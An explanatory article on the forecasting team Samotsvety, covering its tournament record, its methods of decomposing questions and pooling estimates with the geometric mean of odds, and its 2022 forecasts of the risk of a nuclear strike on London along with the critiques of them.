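# Samotsvety's forecasts of nuclear and AI risk and how the team combined its members' estimates

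## 2020 to 2021: the team, its tournament record and its way of combining forecasts

Samotsvety is a team of forecasters who estimate the probability of public events such as wars, elections and advances in technology. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started it around 2020, when they entered an online forecasting tournament together, and it later grew to about fifteen members. The team became known outside forecasting circles in 2022 and 2023, when it published probabilities for a nuclear strike on London, the arrival of artificial general intelligence and a catastrophe caused by AI. CNN, *Wired* and *El País* reported the nuclear figures, according to Samotsvety's *Media mentions*.

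This is "judgmental" forecasting, in which a person weighs the available evidence and states a probability, usually because the data are too sparse for a statistical model. Molly Hickman, a member of Samotsvety, gives a short history of the practice in *How Not To Predict The Future*. The political scientist Philip Tetlock began running forecasting tournaments in 1984 and found that experts did badly in them. His team later did so well in a tournament for the American intelligence community that the organisers cancelled the remaining rounds. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of that project, now gives the title "superforecaster" to people with strong records on short-range questions.

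### The tournament

The founders became known through their forecasts on Foretell, a public forecasting site that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, opened in early 2020. Adam Russell (2022), in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, announced that the site was joining INFER, a larger programme at the University of Maryland. By then, more than 2,000 people had made forecasts on it. In February 2024 it became the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024), but most writing about Samotsvety calls it INFER.

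Participants entered a probability and a short rationale, and updated both as news came in. According to INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), people could also register as a team, which gave them a private place to discuss each question and let them see how their consensus differed from the crowd's.

The site scored forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, averaged over questions, with the outcome counting as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

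$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Some platforms add up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every score and leaves the comparisons between people as they were.)

A raw Brier score depends heavily on how hard the questions were, so Foretell ranked people on a relative Brier score, which subtracts the crowd's score from the forecaster's. A negative number means the forecaster beat the crowd. For example, one of Hickman's mistakes was a September 2022 forecast on whether Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. Hickman gave 72%, and the INFER crowd gave 94%. Xi kept the post, so on that day's numbers Hickman's score was (1 − 0.72)² = 0.078, the crowd's was (1 − 0.94)² = 0.004, and the relative score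 was about +0.075, a small loss.

Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland won the team competition in each of the first two seasons. According to Samotsvety's track-record page, their relative score for 2020, where lower is better, was −0.912, against −0.062 for the next team. In 2021 they scored −3.259, while the second team scored −0.889 and the platform's own "Pro Forecasters" scored −0.267. By comparison, an individual score of +1.70 for the 2020 season ranks 130th out of 152 on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site.

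These margins are large, but they depend on how many questions a team forecast as well as how accurate it was. INFER describes its leaderboard figure as cumulative, and −3.259 must be, since one yes-or-no question can move a relative score by at most 1 (or 2, with the doubled version). A team that beats the crowd by 0.05 on each of sixty questions finishes with −3.0, well ahead of a team that beats it by 0.3 on each of five and finishes with −1.5. A forecast that matches the crowd's adds nothing to a team's score, even when the crowd is right.

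For the same reason, ratios between the scores don't mean much. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), spread the claim that the team was "around twice as good as the next-best team", and journalists and fans have repeated it since. The published scores instead give ratios of about 15 for 2020 and 3.7 for 2021, but these don't measure how many times better the team was, because zero on this scale is the crowd's performance. The scores do support the claim that the team beat the crowd two seasons running, and by more than any other team did.

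The records of individual placings are inconsistent. The track-record page lists 5th, 6th and 7th in 2020, then 1st, 2nd, 4th and 5th in 2021. The team had three members, so the 2021 list presumably includes someone who joined from outside, probably Hickman, whose entry gives 4th place for that season. Lifland's own entry puts him first in both seasons, which conflicts with the 2020 list. Possibly the rankings changed as late questions resolved, since INFER recalculated team rankings whenever it scored a question. These discrepancies don't change the general picture of strong results. *Vox* reported in a profile of the team that the four most accurate forecasters in the site's history were all Samotsvety members, and that the gap between them and fifth place was wider than the gap between fifth and tenth.

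CSET's *Forecasting U.S.-China Decoupling in the Semiconductor Industry* describes Foretell's subject as near-term events where security meets emerging technology. The index of the CSET Foretell blog lists articles on conflict in the South China Sea, the supply of computer chips and the Pentagon's relations with Silicon Valley. Later INFER questions were similar, such as whether Myanmar would hold national elections by the end of 2023. When it published forecasts about AI in January 2023, Samotsvety (2023) warned that its record came mostly from questions on geopolitics and technology that resolve within twelve months. A forecaster who does well on such questions learns the outcomes of dozens a year and can adjust, but nobody has had that kind of practice on questions about 2050 or 2100.

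### Who joined

After the first wins, the founders invited others to join. Lifland wrote in Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts, a September 2022 post, that they looked for people with very strong records and sensible comments, mostly on Good Judgment Open (a public site belonging to the company Good Judgment), with a few from INFER and the forecasting site Metaculus. Some strong forecasters joined through friends, and Lifland noted that this tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes a particular interest in catastrophic risks.

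Samotsvety's track-record page lists sixteen people, including a former public health doctor, a philosopher, a mathematics student, someone who works in finance and a machine-learning PhD student. Eight are superforecasters, but the three founders' entries don't give them that title, so press descriptions of the team as a group of superforecasters are only partly accurate. The founders also took on paid work. In October 2021 they wrote a report on prediction markets inside companies for Upstart, an AI lending firm, according to Samotsvety's list of posts.

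Twelve of the sixteen entries give a Brier score (a measure of squared error) on Good Judgment Open alongside the median score of other participants. All twelve scores were below the median, by between 18% and 37%. Jonathan Mann's was 37% below (0.156 against 0.246), Yagudin's 33%, Sempere's 29% and Lifland's 24%.

Some of that is selection. The team picked people partly for their good scores, which contain some luck, so their later scores would probably be a little nearer the median. The scores also go out of date. According to a note in Sam Glover's entry, his got significantly worse after he stopped updating his forecasts in late 2021. At least one item on the page is evidence of very little, since the team attributes fourth place on Insight Prediction, a small betting site, to "one (1) large bet" that Russia would invade Ukraine.

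### From a question to a set of numbers

The earliest account of how the team worked is in Foretell's *The Making of a Top Forecaster*, from November 2020. Each week the three picked two questions and researched them separately. Sempere said they rarely arrived at the same estimate, so on Sundays they argued about the differences for around an hour. Writing down estimates before talking helps keep people's errors independent, so the errors partly cancel when the estimates are averaged. If people talk first, they tend to make the same mistake.

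The routine became longer and looser as the team added members and took on harder subjects. For most of the published forecasts, someone first defined the question precisely enough that the outcome would settle it. Members then discussed the subject, often after splitting the question into steps. Each member gave a number, and one person pooled the numbers.

Splitting a question into steps is what forecasters call decomposition. Each step gets a probability on the assumption that the steps before it have happened, and multiplying them gives the probability of the whole chain:

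$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A)\times P(B \mid A)\times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

People may have decent intuitions about each link even when they have none about the whole, but the choice of links can strongly affect the answer. Hickman's 72% for Xi came from a different kind of decomposition, in which any one of several events is enough. Hickman listed ways Xi could lose the post (death, a change of title, a coup, retirement), gave each a small probability and calculated the chance that none of them would happen. But it is easy to keep adding events to such a list, and very hard to tell a 3% chance from a 0.1% one. Ten independent events at 3% each already lower the chance of staying to 74%. On a question about AI catastrophe, two decompositions that both seemed plausible to Hickman gave 16.1% and 1.7%. Hickman advises trying several decompositions, averaging them with more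 weight on the ones that make sense, and then consulting one's intuition.

The team also let its members break a question down in different ways. Samotsvety's March 2022 post on nuclear risk set out four steps but reported that some of the eight forecasters, three of whom were guests from outside the team, preferred to divide the question differently. For the October 2022 update, the group drew up new steps and published every individual forecast. It asked forecasters for their main reasons as well as their numbers, because readers had wanted to see the reasoning. The AI forecasts of September 2022 came from a survey that Lifland sent round after members had gone through a long report on the subject in weekly meetings.

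Samotsvety seems never to have published a fixed protocol. Neither its list of posts, which runs from 2021 to 2024, nor the list of projects on its site includes one. Each post describes its method in a few lines, and the methods differ between posts.

### Pooling

Pooling means turning several people's probabilities for one event into a single probability. Samotsvety normally does this using odds rather than by averaging the probabilities directly. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p), so 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999.

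To get the geometric mean of odds, multiply the odds of all n forecasters and take the n-th root:

$$O = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{O}{1+O}$$

The second formula converts the result back into a probability.

If one forecaster gives a probability of 10% and another gives 0.1%, their odds are 0.1111 and 0.001001. The geometric mean of those odds is √(0.1111 × 0.001001), or 0.01055, which is a probability of 1.04%. The ordinary average of the two forecasts is 5.05%, nearly five times as high. If the second forecaster drops to 0.01%, the ordinary average barely changes, to 5.005%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to a probability of 0.33%. The geometric mean is therefore much more sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. For forecasts between, say, 30% and 70%, the two methods give nearly the same answer.

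The team took the rule from a 2021 post by the researcher Jaime Sevilla, *When pooling forecasts, use the geometric mean of odds*, which it cites in its March 2022 post. The team's footnote mentions two alternatives: a more complicated method of Sevilla's that the team had not yet fully understood, and an approach that pools how far each person departs from the base rate (how often such events have happened before). The team kept the simple rule because the alternatives had been tested less or were more likely to overfit. The choice of rule was disputed later in 2022.

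Because this method is so sensitive to small numbers, one person who forecasts one in a hundred million can sharply lower the whole group's estimate. Trimming reduces this problem by removing the single highest and single lowest forecasts before pooling. The people who made those forecasts still have some influence, as Samotsvety's October 2022 update shows with an invented example. Suppose five forecasters give odds of 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Trimming leaves 1, 10 and 100, whose geometric mean is 10, or a probability of 91%. If the most sceptical forecaster had not taken part, trimming would have removed the 1 and the 1,000 instead, and the pooled odds would have been 31.6, or 97%.

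The team trimmed its members' estimates in both of its 2022 nuclear forecasts and in its September 2022 AI forecasts. In January 2023 it kept all eight forecasts, and listed the ordinary mean first and the geometric mean of odds last. This made little difference, because the eight forecasts were close together and the two methods agreed to within about a percentage point.

Removing the highest and lowest forecasts can change the aggregate a good deal when the forecasts are far apart. In October 2024 the team estimated the chance that various calamities would kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten (Samotsvety, 2024). It used the geometric mean of odds for some calamities and a single best model for others, and did not mention trimming. For an American civil war, the six forecasts were 2%, 0.5%, 3%, 2%, 0.05% and 2%, and the published aggregate was 0.92%. Recalculating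 the aggregate shows that it included all six. Removing the highest and lowest, as in 2022, would have given 1.4%.

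## March 2022: the risk of dying in a nuclear strike on London

Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, eight forecasters tried to work out whether people should leave big cities in case of a nuclear war. Samotsvety published their answer on the Effective Altruism Forum on 10 March. The team's participants were Yagudin, Sempere, Lifland, Jonathan Mann and Juan Cambeiro, and the guests were Gregory Lewis, Daniel Filan and a forecaster who uses the name belikewater.

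Samotsvety picked London because it seemed to be at high risk and is a hub for effective altruists. The question was how likely a person in London was to die in a nuclear explosion there by 10 April. The answer would be zero if no weapon hit the city, and otherwise the share of Londoners who died, reduced to allow for reasonable people who had seen the warning signs and left. The estimate therefore applies to someone who follows the news and is ready to leave, and the average Londoner would have been in more danger.

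### Multiplying the steps

The forecasters split the question into four steps, roughly following an earlier analysis by Jacob Hilton. They estimated a 0.067% chance that a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO would kill at least one person within the month. Given such an exchange, they estimated an 18% chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London. If one did, they gave an informed person a 25% chance of failing to get out beforehand, and estimated that 78% of the people still there would die.

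$$0.00067 \times 0.18 \times 0.25 \times 0.78 \approx 0.000024$$

The estimated risk was 24 micromorts. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. Someone with fifty years left to live would lose 0.000024 × 50 years, or about ten hours, on average. The team thought the lost work and hassle of moving away would outweigh this, so it advised people to stay. For San Francisco and most other major cities, it estimated 12 to 16 micromorts.

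The result depends heavily on trimming. With nobody's forecasts removed, the pooled estimate was 3.1 micromorts, about an eighth of the published one. Individual answers ranged from 0.0001 micromorts (one chance in ten billion) to 112.5. In a geometric mean of eight forecasts, making one forecast ten thousand times lower divides the result by about three. Trimming seems to have raised the estimate for the first step alone from 0.034% to 0.067%.

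The team trimmed the estimates for each step separately, which in one case kept a mistake from affecting the result. Sempere had estimated about a 5% chance of a weapon hitting London, partly on the assumption that defences might intercept it. A reader pointed out that London has no missile shield and that modern warheads rarely fail, and Sempere raised the estimate to 8–10%. The team's overall figure of 24 micromorts did not change, because 5% was the lowest estimate for that step and trimming had already removed it.

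### The base rate and the crisis

Nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so the forecasters had no simple frequency to start from. Sempere's published model uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in n years a probability of 1/(n + 2) of happening in the next year. The model counts from 1953, its date for Russia acquiring nuclear weapons, and gets 1/71, or 1.4% a year and 0.118% a month. Sempere then halved the monthly figure to 0.059% because the rule "tends to overestimate stuff".

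One defence of the halving was that a nuclear war would have to follow some earlier event, such as direct fighting between Russia and NATO, which has not happened either. The rule should then give the chance of that earlier event, and the chance of nuclear war would be some fraction of it. A reader suggested a more principled correction, which adds the odds one would give with no knowledge of history, say 20 to 1 against a nuclear war in any year, to the rule's 70 to 1. The result is 90 to 1, or 1.1% a year, compared with 0.7% from halving. Yagudin explained that adding odds this way is legitimate because it amounts to starting from a different prior distribution.

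Sempere's model does not adjust for the war in Ukraine. Lifland put the risk in a normal year at about 0.1% and raised it tenfold for the crisis, which gives 0.08% a month. Their monthly figures are nearly the same, but their normal-year rates differ by a factor of seven, so their agreement is weaker support for the 0.067% figure than it appears.

Several readers thought the estimate too low for such a dangerous month. One compared it to predicting whether a flight will leave on time during a winter storm, when the rate of delays in storms is much more useful than the average rate. For nuclear war, this reader wanted to look at the Cuban missile crisis, the fall of the Soviet Union and perhaps half a dozen other tense periods. The reader also doubted that the total risk over the past seventy years was below 50%. Spread evenly over eight crises, a total risk of 50% is about 8% per crisis,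 more than a hundred times the panel's figure for the month.

The forecasters agreed that the month was riskier than average but thought it much milder than the Cuban missile crisis. They suggested comparing it with the invasions of Finland, Afghanistan, Georgia and Crimea. They also argued that by March each side had a fair idea of the other's limits, and understood that NATO could arm Ukraine but could not impose a no-fly zone. Another commenter added that there have been many near misses and none led to nuclear war, which suggests that the typical near miss is not very dangerous.

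Yagudin's answer was the most useful, because it puts a ceiling on how far a crisis can raise the risk. The overall chance of war is at least the chance of the crisis times the chance of war given the crisis, so

$$\frac{P(\text{war} \mid \text{crisis})}{P(\text{war})} \le \frac{1}{P(\text{crisis})}$$

A forecaster could say that the crisis had made war a hundred times more likely than usual only if they had given events in Ukraine less than a 1% chance beforehand. Yagudin thought a reasonable forecaster would have given a serious worsening there more than a 10% chance, so the risk should rise tenfold at most. The reader who had made the flight analogy accepted this and stopped suggesting that the forecast might be a hundred times too low, but still thought that ten times was reasonable.

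I think the ceiling is less firm for a single month than for a year.

If such a crisis has a 10% chance of starting in any given year and its dangerous phase lasts three months, a given month has only a 2.5% chance of falling in that phase, so the risk during it can be at most forty times the normal rate. The argument also limits only this ratio, so it cannot correct an estimate that started from the wrong normal rate.

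Lifland at first put 25% on the pooled estimate being at least ten times too low, including 5% on its being a hundred times too low. A reader showed what this implies for the average risk, where X is the published estimate:

$$0.75X + 0.20 \times 10X + 0.05 \times 100X = 7.75X$$

Lifland then cut those chances to about 10% and 0.5%, mainly because of Yagudin's argument, but still thought the estimate should roughly double. The headline figure stayed at 24 micromorts.

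### Scoblic's critique

Later in March, J. Peter Scoblic posted a detailed critique of Samotsvety's forecast. Scoblic was a senior fellow at New America, a think tank, and had worked on the Senate's approval of New START, a treaty that limits American and Russian nuclear weapons. He was reluctant to put numbers on the risk of nuclear war, but did so to find out where he and Samotsvety disagreed. Josh Rosenberg, who worked with Tetlock's research team, edited the piece, and the two showed Scoblic's forecast to Samotsvety before posting it.

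| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.6 |
| Nuclear weapon hits London, given an exchange | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| Informed person fails to leave in time | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Share of people who die | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Risk of death within a month | 24 micromorts | 370 micromorts | 15 |

Scoblic started his estimate with conventional war, because a nuclear exchange has no precedent. Conventional fighting would almost certainly come first, and it has at least some precedents, such as a 2018 battle in Syria between American troops and Russian mercenaries that did not escalate. He estimated a 5% chance of a conventional war between Russia and NATO within a year, with at least 100 soldiers killed, and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear. He based the 25% on his own judgment and the widely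 varying answers of nuclear experts he had asked. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1.25% a year, or about 0.10% a month.

Scoblic also doubted the panel's reasons for a low base rate. The forecasters had cited "new de-escalation methods" since the Cold War and linked to an article on the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963. They had also cited lessons from past close calls, but he replied that Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin were the people who needed to have learned them. Several arms control treaties had also collapsed, and both countries were developing low-yield weapons that some experts consider more tempting to use. These are good objections, although his own figure for this step was only about one and a half times the panel's.

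Scoblic and the forecasters disagreed most about London. The forecasters put the chance of a strike on the city at 18% if Russia and NATO exchanged nuclear fire, which implies an 82% chance that the exchange would stop before it reached London. Strategists have argued since the start of the Cold War over whether anyone could control escalation, and Scoblic thought the forecasters had taken a confident position on an open question. They had reasoned that Russia would be less likely to target huge numbers of civilians, but Russian doctrine calls for strikes on "administrative and political centers", which include London. Scoblic considered 50% defensible but raised his own estimate to 65%, citing the general in charge of American nuclear forces, who had said in 2018 that the annual exercise always ended in global nuclear war.

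He assumed that people would try to leave after nuclear weapons had gone off in Europe, when everyone else would be leaving too. He thought a single tactical weapon would kill about 8% of people in central London, but accepted an estimate of 78% after the team explained that it had included attacks with larger weapons.

Scoblic also disliked the units, and wrote that hours of lost productivity trivialise the apocalypse. One reader replied that the units made the forecast usable, since people could compare them with the cost of renting somewhere else for a month. On Scoblic's own numbers, a month in London reduced the life expectancy of someone with fifty years to live by almost a week. Yet he was living a few blocks from the White House and did not suggest leaving, because he expected conventional fighting to give some warning. He said he would happily attend a conference in London.

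### Do two adjustments close the gap?

Yagudin and Sempere replied that two changes would "bridge the order of magnitude" between the forecasts. The first concerned evacuation. They had in mind readers who would leave early, and pointed to podcast host Robert Wiblin's list of triggers for leaving London. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained the difference well in *Ukraine Post #8*. He considered 25% fair for someone who leaves when conventional war begins, and 70% for someone who waits for the first nuclear weapon. Scoblic agreed that people who followed Wiblin's triggers would have a much better chance, but wondered how many would do so and whether they could stay away for months.

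The other change concerned the base rate. Luisa Rodríguez, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2019), had put the risk of nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year. This was the ordinary average of three estimates:

- 0.9%, from a model of accidental war that draws on past false alarms
- 0.24%, from a survey of 50 national security experts
- 0.01%, from superforecasters' answers in 2018 about the period up to 2021

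Rodríguez called the results "deceptively precise" and noted that she had taken a simple average because she lacked time. The geometric mean is 0.13%, and Yagudin and Sempere argued that starting from that figure could explain a further factor of 1.5 to 3. Scoblic accepted the point about averaging and said it would lower his probability a bit. He admitted that he had not looked closely at Rodríguez's sources.

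The 0.13% depends heavily on the superforecasters' figure, since the geometric mean of the other two estimates is 0.46%. Samotsvety trusted the superforecasters' figure most, but Rodríguez had derived it indirectly, by multiplying a 1% chance of a nuclear attack anywhere by a 3% chance that it would kill someone in Russia.

The two adjustments narrow the gap but don't close it. Replacing Scoblic's 70% with 25% lowers his result from 370 to about 130 micromorts. Yagudin and Sempere said that this adjustment alone brought his estimate within their panel's range, but 130 is slightly above the published maximum of 112.5. The second adjustment, dividing by 1.5 to 3, lowers the result to between 44 and 88 micromorts, which is still about two to four times the panel's 24.

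Scoblic mentioned in passing that he would raise Rodríguez's rate from 0.38% to 0.65%, but his table does not use her rate. He calculated his result from the 5% and the 25%. If he adopted all of the panel's numbers except the chance of a strike on London, he would still get 85 micromorts.

The disagreement over that step was not resolved. Yagudin and Sempere argued that a hard question need not have an answer near 50%. They listed four outcomes (a one-off accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe, and escalation to somewhere like London) and said that complete ignorance would give each of them 25%. They then put the last one lower because Russia and NATO would both want to avoid destruction. Scoblic replied that anyone could make escalation look as unlikely as they liked by listing more kinds of containment. He also thought the incentives could work the other way, since a country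 that expects an attack has reason to launch before it loses its weapons. His point about the list seems right, and containment in Ukraine is an odd entry because the step already assumes an exchange between Russia and NATO.

Yagudin and Sempere added that experts tend to be more pessimistic than forecasters. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament later in 2022, nuclear experts gave a median 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and superforecasters gave 4%. The two groups were much closer on whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, at 4.5% and 4%, although only four nuclear experts answered that question.

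Both sides' numbers were later misreported. In its October 2022 update, Samotsvety listed Scoblic's 5% as the chance of a nuclear exchange within a month, when he had meant a conventional war within a year. This implied a 3.2% monthly chance of a strike on London, nearly fifty times his actual figure of about 0.07%. In June, a CNN commentary by Scoblic and Mandel (2022), as Sempere quotes it, had given 0.8% as the team's probability of a Russian nuclear strike on London before February 2023. That was the team's yearly figure for any nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO.

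No nuclear weapon hit London by 10 April. The panel had given this a probability of 99.99% and Scoblic 99.93%, so the outcome is almost no evidence about whose forecast was more accurate.

### The Carnegie workshops

Scoblic had quoted James Acton, co-director of the Nuclear Policy Program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, as saying that he could not estimate even the order of magnitude of the risk of nuclear use. Carnegie later brought forecasters and nuclear experts together to see how much they disagreed. Its *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three one-day workshops in 2024, on North Korea, Russia and China, with 36 participants in all. The participants included Scoblic, as well as Rosenberg and Sam Glover of the Forecasting Research Institute.

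Each workshop used four invented crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance of escalation through five thresholds: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by America's adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear attack on an American state. They could also give probabilities for skipping a threshold. They discussed how each threshold might be crossed but did not share their estimates, to avoid influencing one another.

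The participants' answers differed by many orders of magnitude, and by twenty for the chance of an attack on an American state in one of the Chinese scenarios. If that crisis happened once a second, the expected wait for such an attack would be about eleven seconds by one participant's estimate and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. The researchers found no relationship between participants' fields of expertise and their estimates, which counts against the idea that Scoblic's numbers were higher because he is an expert.

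The results on controlling escalation somewhat support Samotsvety. In about two-thirds of cases, participants thought a nuclear war was most likely to stop after the adversary's regional use and least likely to reach an American state, which implies a chance of less than one in three of it getting that far. But the comparison with London is loose, because Carnegie counted a nuclear test or demonstration outside the adversary's own territory as "use", and it is easier to stop after a test than after an exchange that has killed people.

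The workshops also exposed a difficulty with splitting such questions into steps, because people who give similar probabilities for a step may be imagining quite different wars. On average, a participant's numbers implied a 70–75% chance that an all-out war would follow one particular path through the thresholds. But participants disagreed about which path was likeliest, naming between five and eight different ones for every scenario.

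The Carnegie Endowment cited the March 2022 forecast as an earlier case of extreme disagreement, with answers spanning seven orders of magnitude. (Samotsvety's footnote gives a range of about six. Carnegie's maximum is 200 micromorts, which would put Scoblic's adjusted 130 inside the panel's range.) Carnegie recommended that forecasters give nuclear probabilities to one significant figure at most, or perhaps only to the nearest power of ten, and state their uncertainty prominently. Some forecasts are still more precise than that. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2026) puts the chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2030 at 1.3%, or 3.4% if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region and 1.1% if it does not.

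## October 2022: the nuclear update and the dispute over averaging

By the start of October 2022, Russia was losing ground in Ukraine. Vladimir Putin had ordered a partial mobilisation, declared occupied regions to be part of Russia and hinted again at using nuclear weapons. Samotsvety updated its forecast of the nuclear risk to London with seven forecasters, including Yagudin, Sempere and Jonathan Mann. The first step in the March forecast had been a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO, but the first step in the new one was Russian nuclear use in Ukraine. The forecasters estimated the probability of each step happening within a month and within a year.

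| Step | Within a month | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 5.3% | 16% |
| Nuclear conflict spreads beyond Ukraine, given use | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| A nuclear weapon hits London, given spread | 14% | 23% |
| London hit by this route | 0.02% | 0.36% |

The 0.02% covers one to three months because each step in the forecast is given its own month. The March figures had implied 0.012% for a single month. The team guessed that most readers would still lose more by leaving big cities than by staying, but thought the choice was closer than before. It advised people to leave if Russia used even a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. By its estimates, the chance of a strike on London would then be about 0.4%.

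Forecasters who thought nuclear use unlikely argued that one battlefield weapon would achieve little along a thousand-kilometre front and would alienate India. They also pointed out that Ukraine had already crossed stated red lines, for instance by striking Crimea, without a nuclear response. Others remembered that superforecasters had underestimated Putin's appetite for risk before the invasion. One cited a Good Judgment Open rule of thumb never to forecast below 5% when a decision depends on one person, because outsiders can't see that person's constraints and incentives.

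A reader of the first version of Samotsvety's post on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that a pooled figure didn't match the individual forecasts. Sempere found that he had left out the last forecaster's estimate. He corrected the figures and said they were very sensitive to individual forecasts.

Sempere also worried that the increase since March showed earlier overconfidence. A good forecaster's probability should already allow for news that might come later, so it shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. He felt that his own probability hadn't allowed for such news, and that the team should perhaps give probabilities closer to 50%. His colleagues answered that the earlier forecast had covered only one month, and that what happened might have been among the worst 10–20% of possible outcomes.

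The colleagues have the stronger argument, at least on the corrected numbers. If 0.012% is a sound probability, later estimates of the same event must average 0.012%, so the estimate can double up to half the time. The later estimate of 0.019% was less than double the first and covered a different, longer period, so it is weak evidence of overconfidence. Sempere had a second regret, which the correction didn't affect. A former senior American official had told him there was a 20% chance of Russian nuclear use by the end of the year, and he had dismissed that as too high.

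### The outcome

Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine that month or in the following year, and no nuclear weapon hit London. On 19 October Sempere had already called the estimates a bit dated. He had polled a few more forecasters, who gave lower numbers.

As in March, the outcome is very weak evidence about who forecast well. The seven forecasts for Russian nuclear use within a month ranged from 0.1% to 27%, so even the highest gave a 73% chance of the actual outcome, no use, compared with 99.9% for the lowest. Someone who had considered those two forecasters equally credible should now favour the lower one by only 58% to 42%.

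The evidence is even weaker for London. Forecasts of 0.02% and 0.2% differ tenfold, but each quiet month favours the lower one by a factor of only 1.002. It would take about 1,660 such months, or nearly 140 years, to favour the lower forecast by twenty to one.

### The individual forecasts

Samotsvety published every forecast without names, so the letters below follow the order in which it listed them. The last two columns compare the product of each person's monthly probabilities for the individual steps with that person's direct estimate of the probability that London would be hit in October.

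| Forecaster | Use in Ukraine | Spread | London hit | Product | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 15% | 40% | 1.6% | 1% |
| B | 4% | 9% | 15% | 0.054% | 0.056% |
| C | 2% | 0.13% | 99.85% | 0.0026% | 0.125% |
| D | 0.1% | 0.001% | 5% | 0.00000005% | 0.000001% |
| E | 9% | 1% | 2% | 0.0018% | 0.014% |
| F | 8% | 30% | 0.2% | 0.0048% | 0.12% |
| G | 7% | 5% | 50% | 0.18% | 0.1% |
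| Pooled, trimmed | 5.3% | 2.5% | 14% | 0.012% | 0.066% |

The direct answers pool to 0.066%, more than three times the 0.019% from multiplying the pooled steps. Sempere had expected the direct figure to be lower, because the steps cover up to three months and the direct question covered only October. He thought a threefold difference was fairly normal for events with probabilities below 1%, and gave more weight to the estimate from the steps.

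A reader checked each person's answers and found that four of the seven direct answers were at least eight times the person's own product. The reader considered this implausible and concluded that the pooling was mainly filtering out answers nobody had thought through carefully. One team member blamed the speed of the exercise, which they compared to the work of an emergency response team. Another had predicted the mismatch and said the team should have checked for it and discussed it before publishing.

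Two of those four forecasters have a good defence, though, because the steps cover only a war that spreads from Ukraine, while the direct question also covers other routes, such as a launch after a false alarm. The team had asked separately for the chance of a strike on London in October if Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, and C gave 0.125%. Adding that route to the products for B, C and D gives almost exactly their direct answers. Only E and F still have direct answers far above their own totals, about five and nine times as high. Pooling everyone's totals for both routes gives 0.034%, so the missing route explains much of the gap.

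Trimming each step separately causes another problem, because it drops different people each time. It removes A and D from the first step, D and F from the second, and C and F from the third. F thought that a nuclear war would spread easily but almost never reach London, and trimming discards both estimates. The published 0.019% therefore doesn't represent the opinion of any fixed group of five. Multiplying each person's steps first and then trimming gives 0.012%.

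The choice of pooling rule matters even more:

| Rule | Russian use, month | Russian use, year | London in October, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds, trimmed | 5.3% | 16% | 0.066% |
| Geometric mean of odds, all seven | 4.0% | 12% | 0.020% |
| Median | 7% | 11% | 0.10% |
| Ordinary mean | 8.2% | 19% | 0.20% |

The four rules agree to within a factor of about two for Russian use but differ by a factor of ten for London, largely because D's forecast there was one in a hundred million. If D had said one in ten thousand, the untrimmed geometric mean would have been 0.074% instead of 0.020%. The ordinary mean is sensitive to high forecasts instead, and A's 1% accounts for about 70% of it.

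### The case for the geometric mean of odds

Samotsvety took its rule from a 2021 post by Jaime Sevilla, who relied mainly on a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues. Satopää's team compared ways of pooling the forecasts of 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than the ordinary mean or the median. An "extremized" version, which raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one and so moves the pooled probability away from 50%, did better still.

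A commenter then tested the rules on 847 resolved Metaculus questions. The geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.130, the median 0.134 and the ordinary mean 0.138. Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than changing the rule, and lowered even the ordinary mean's score to 0.122.

These results are useful for a question like Russian nuclear use but almost irrelevant to the London forecast. Metaculus did not accept forecasts below 1%, so nobody in that test could have entered a number as low as D's. The Brier score also differs little between such low forecasts. If London survives, a forecast of 0.2% scores only 0.000004 worse than one of 0.02%.

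A theoretical argument also favors the geometric mean of odds. It is externally Bayesian, meaning that a group gets the same result whether it pools its forecasts before or after updating on shared evidence. Suppose one forecaster says 10% and another says 0.1%, and both then see evidence that they agree multiplies the odds by ten. The geometric mean of odds gives 9.5% in either order, while the ordinary mean gives 35% if they pool first and 27% if they update first. Among rules that treat all forecasters equally, only the geometric mean of odds has this property.

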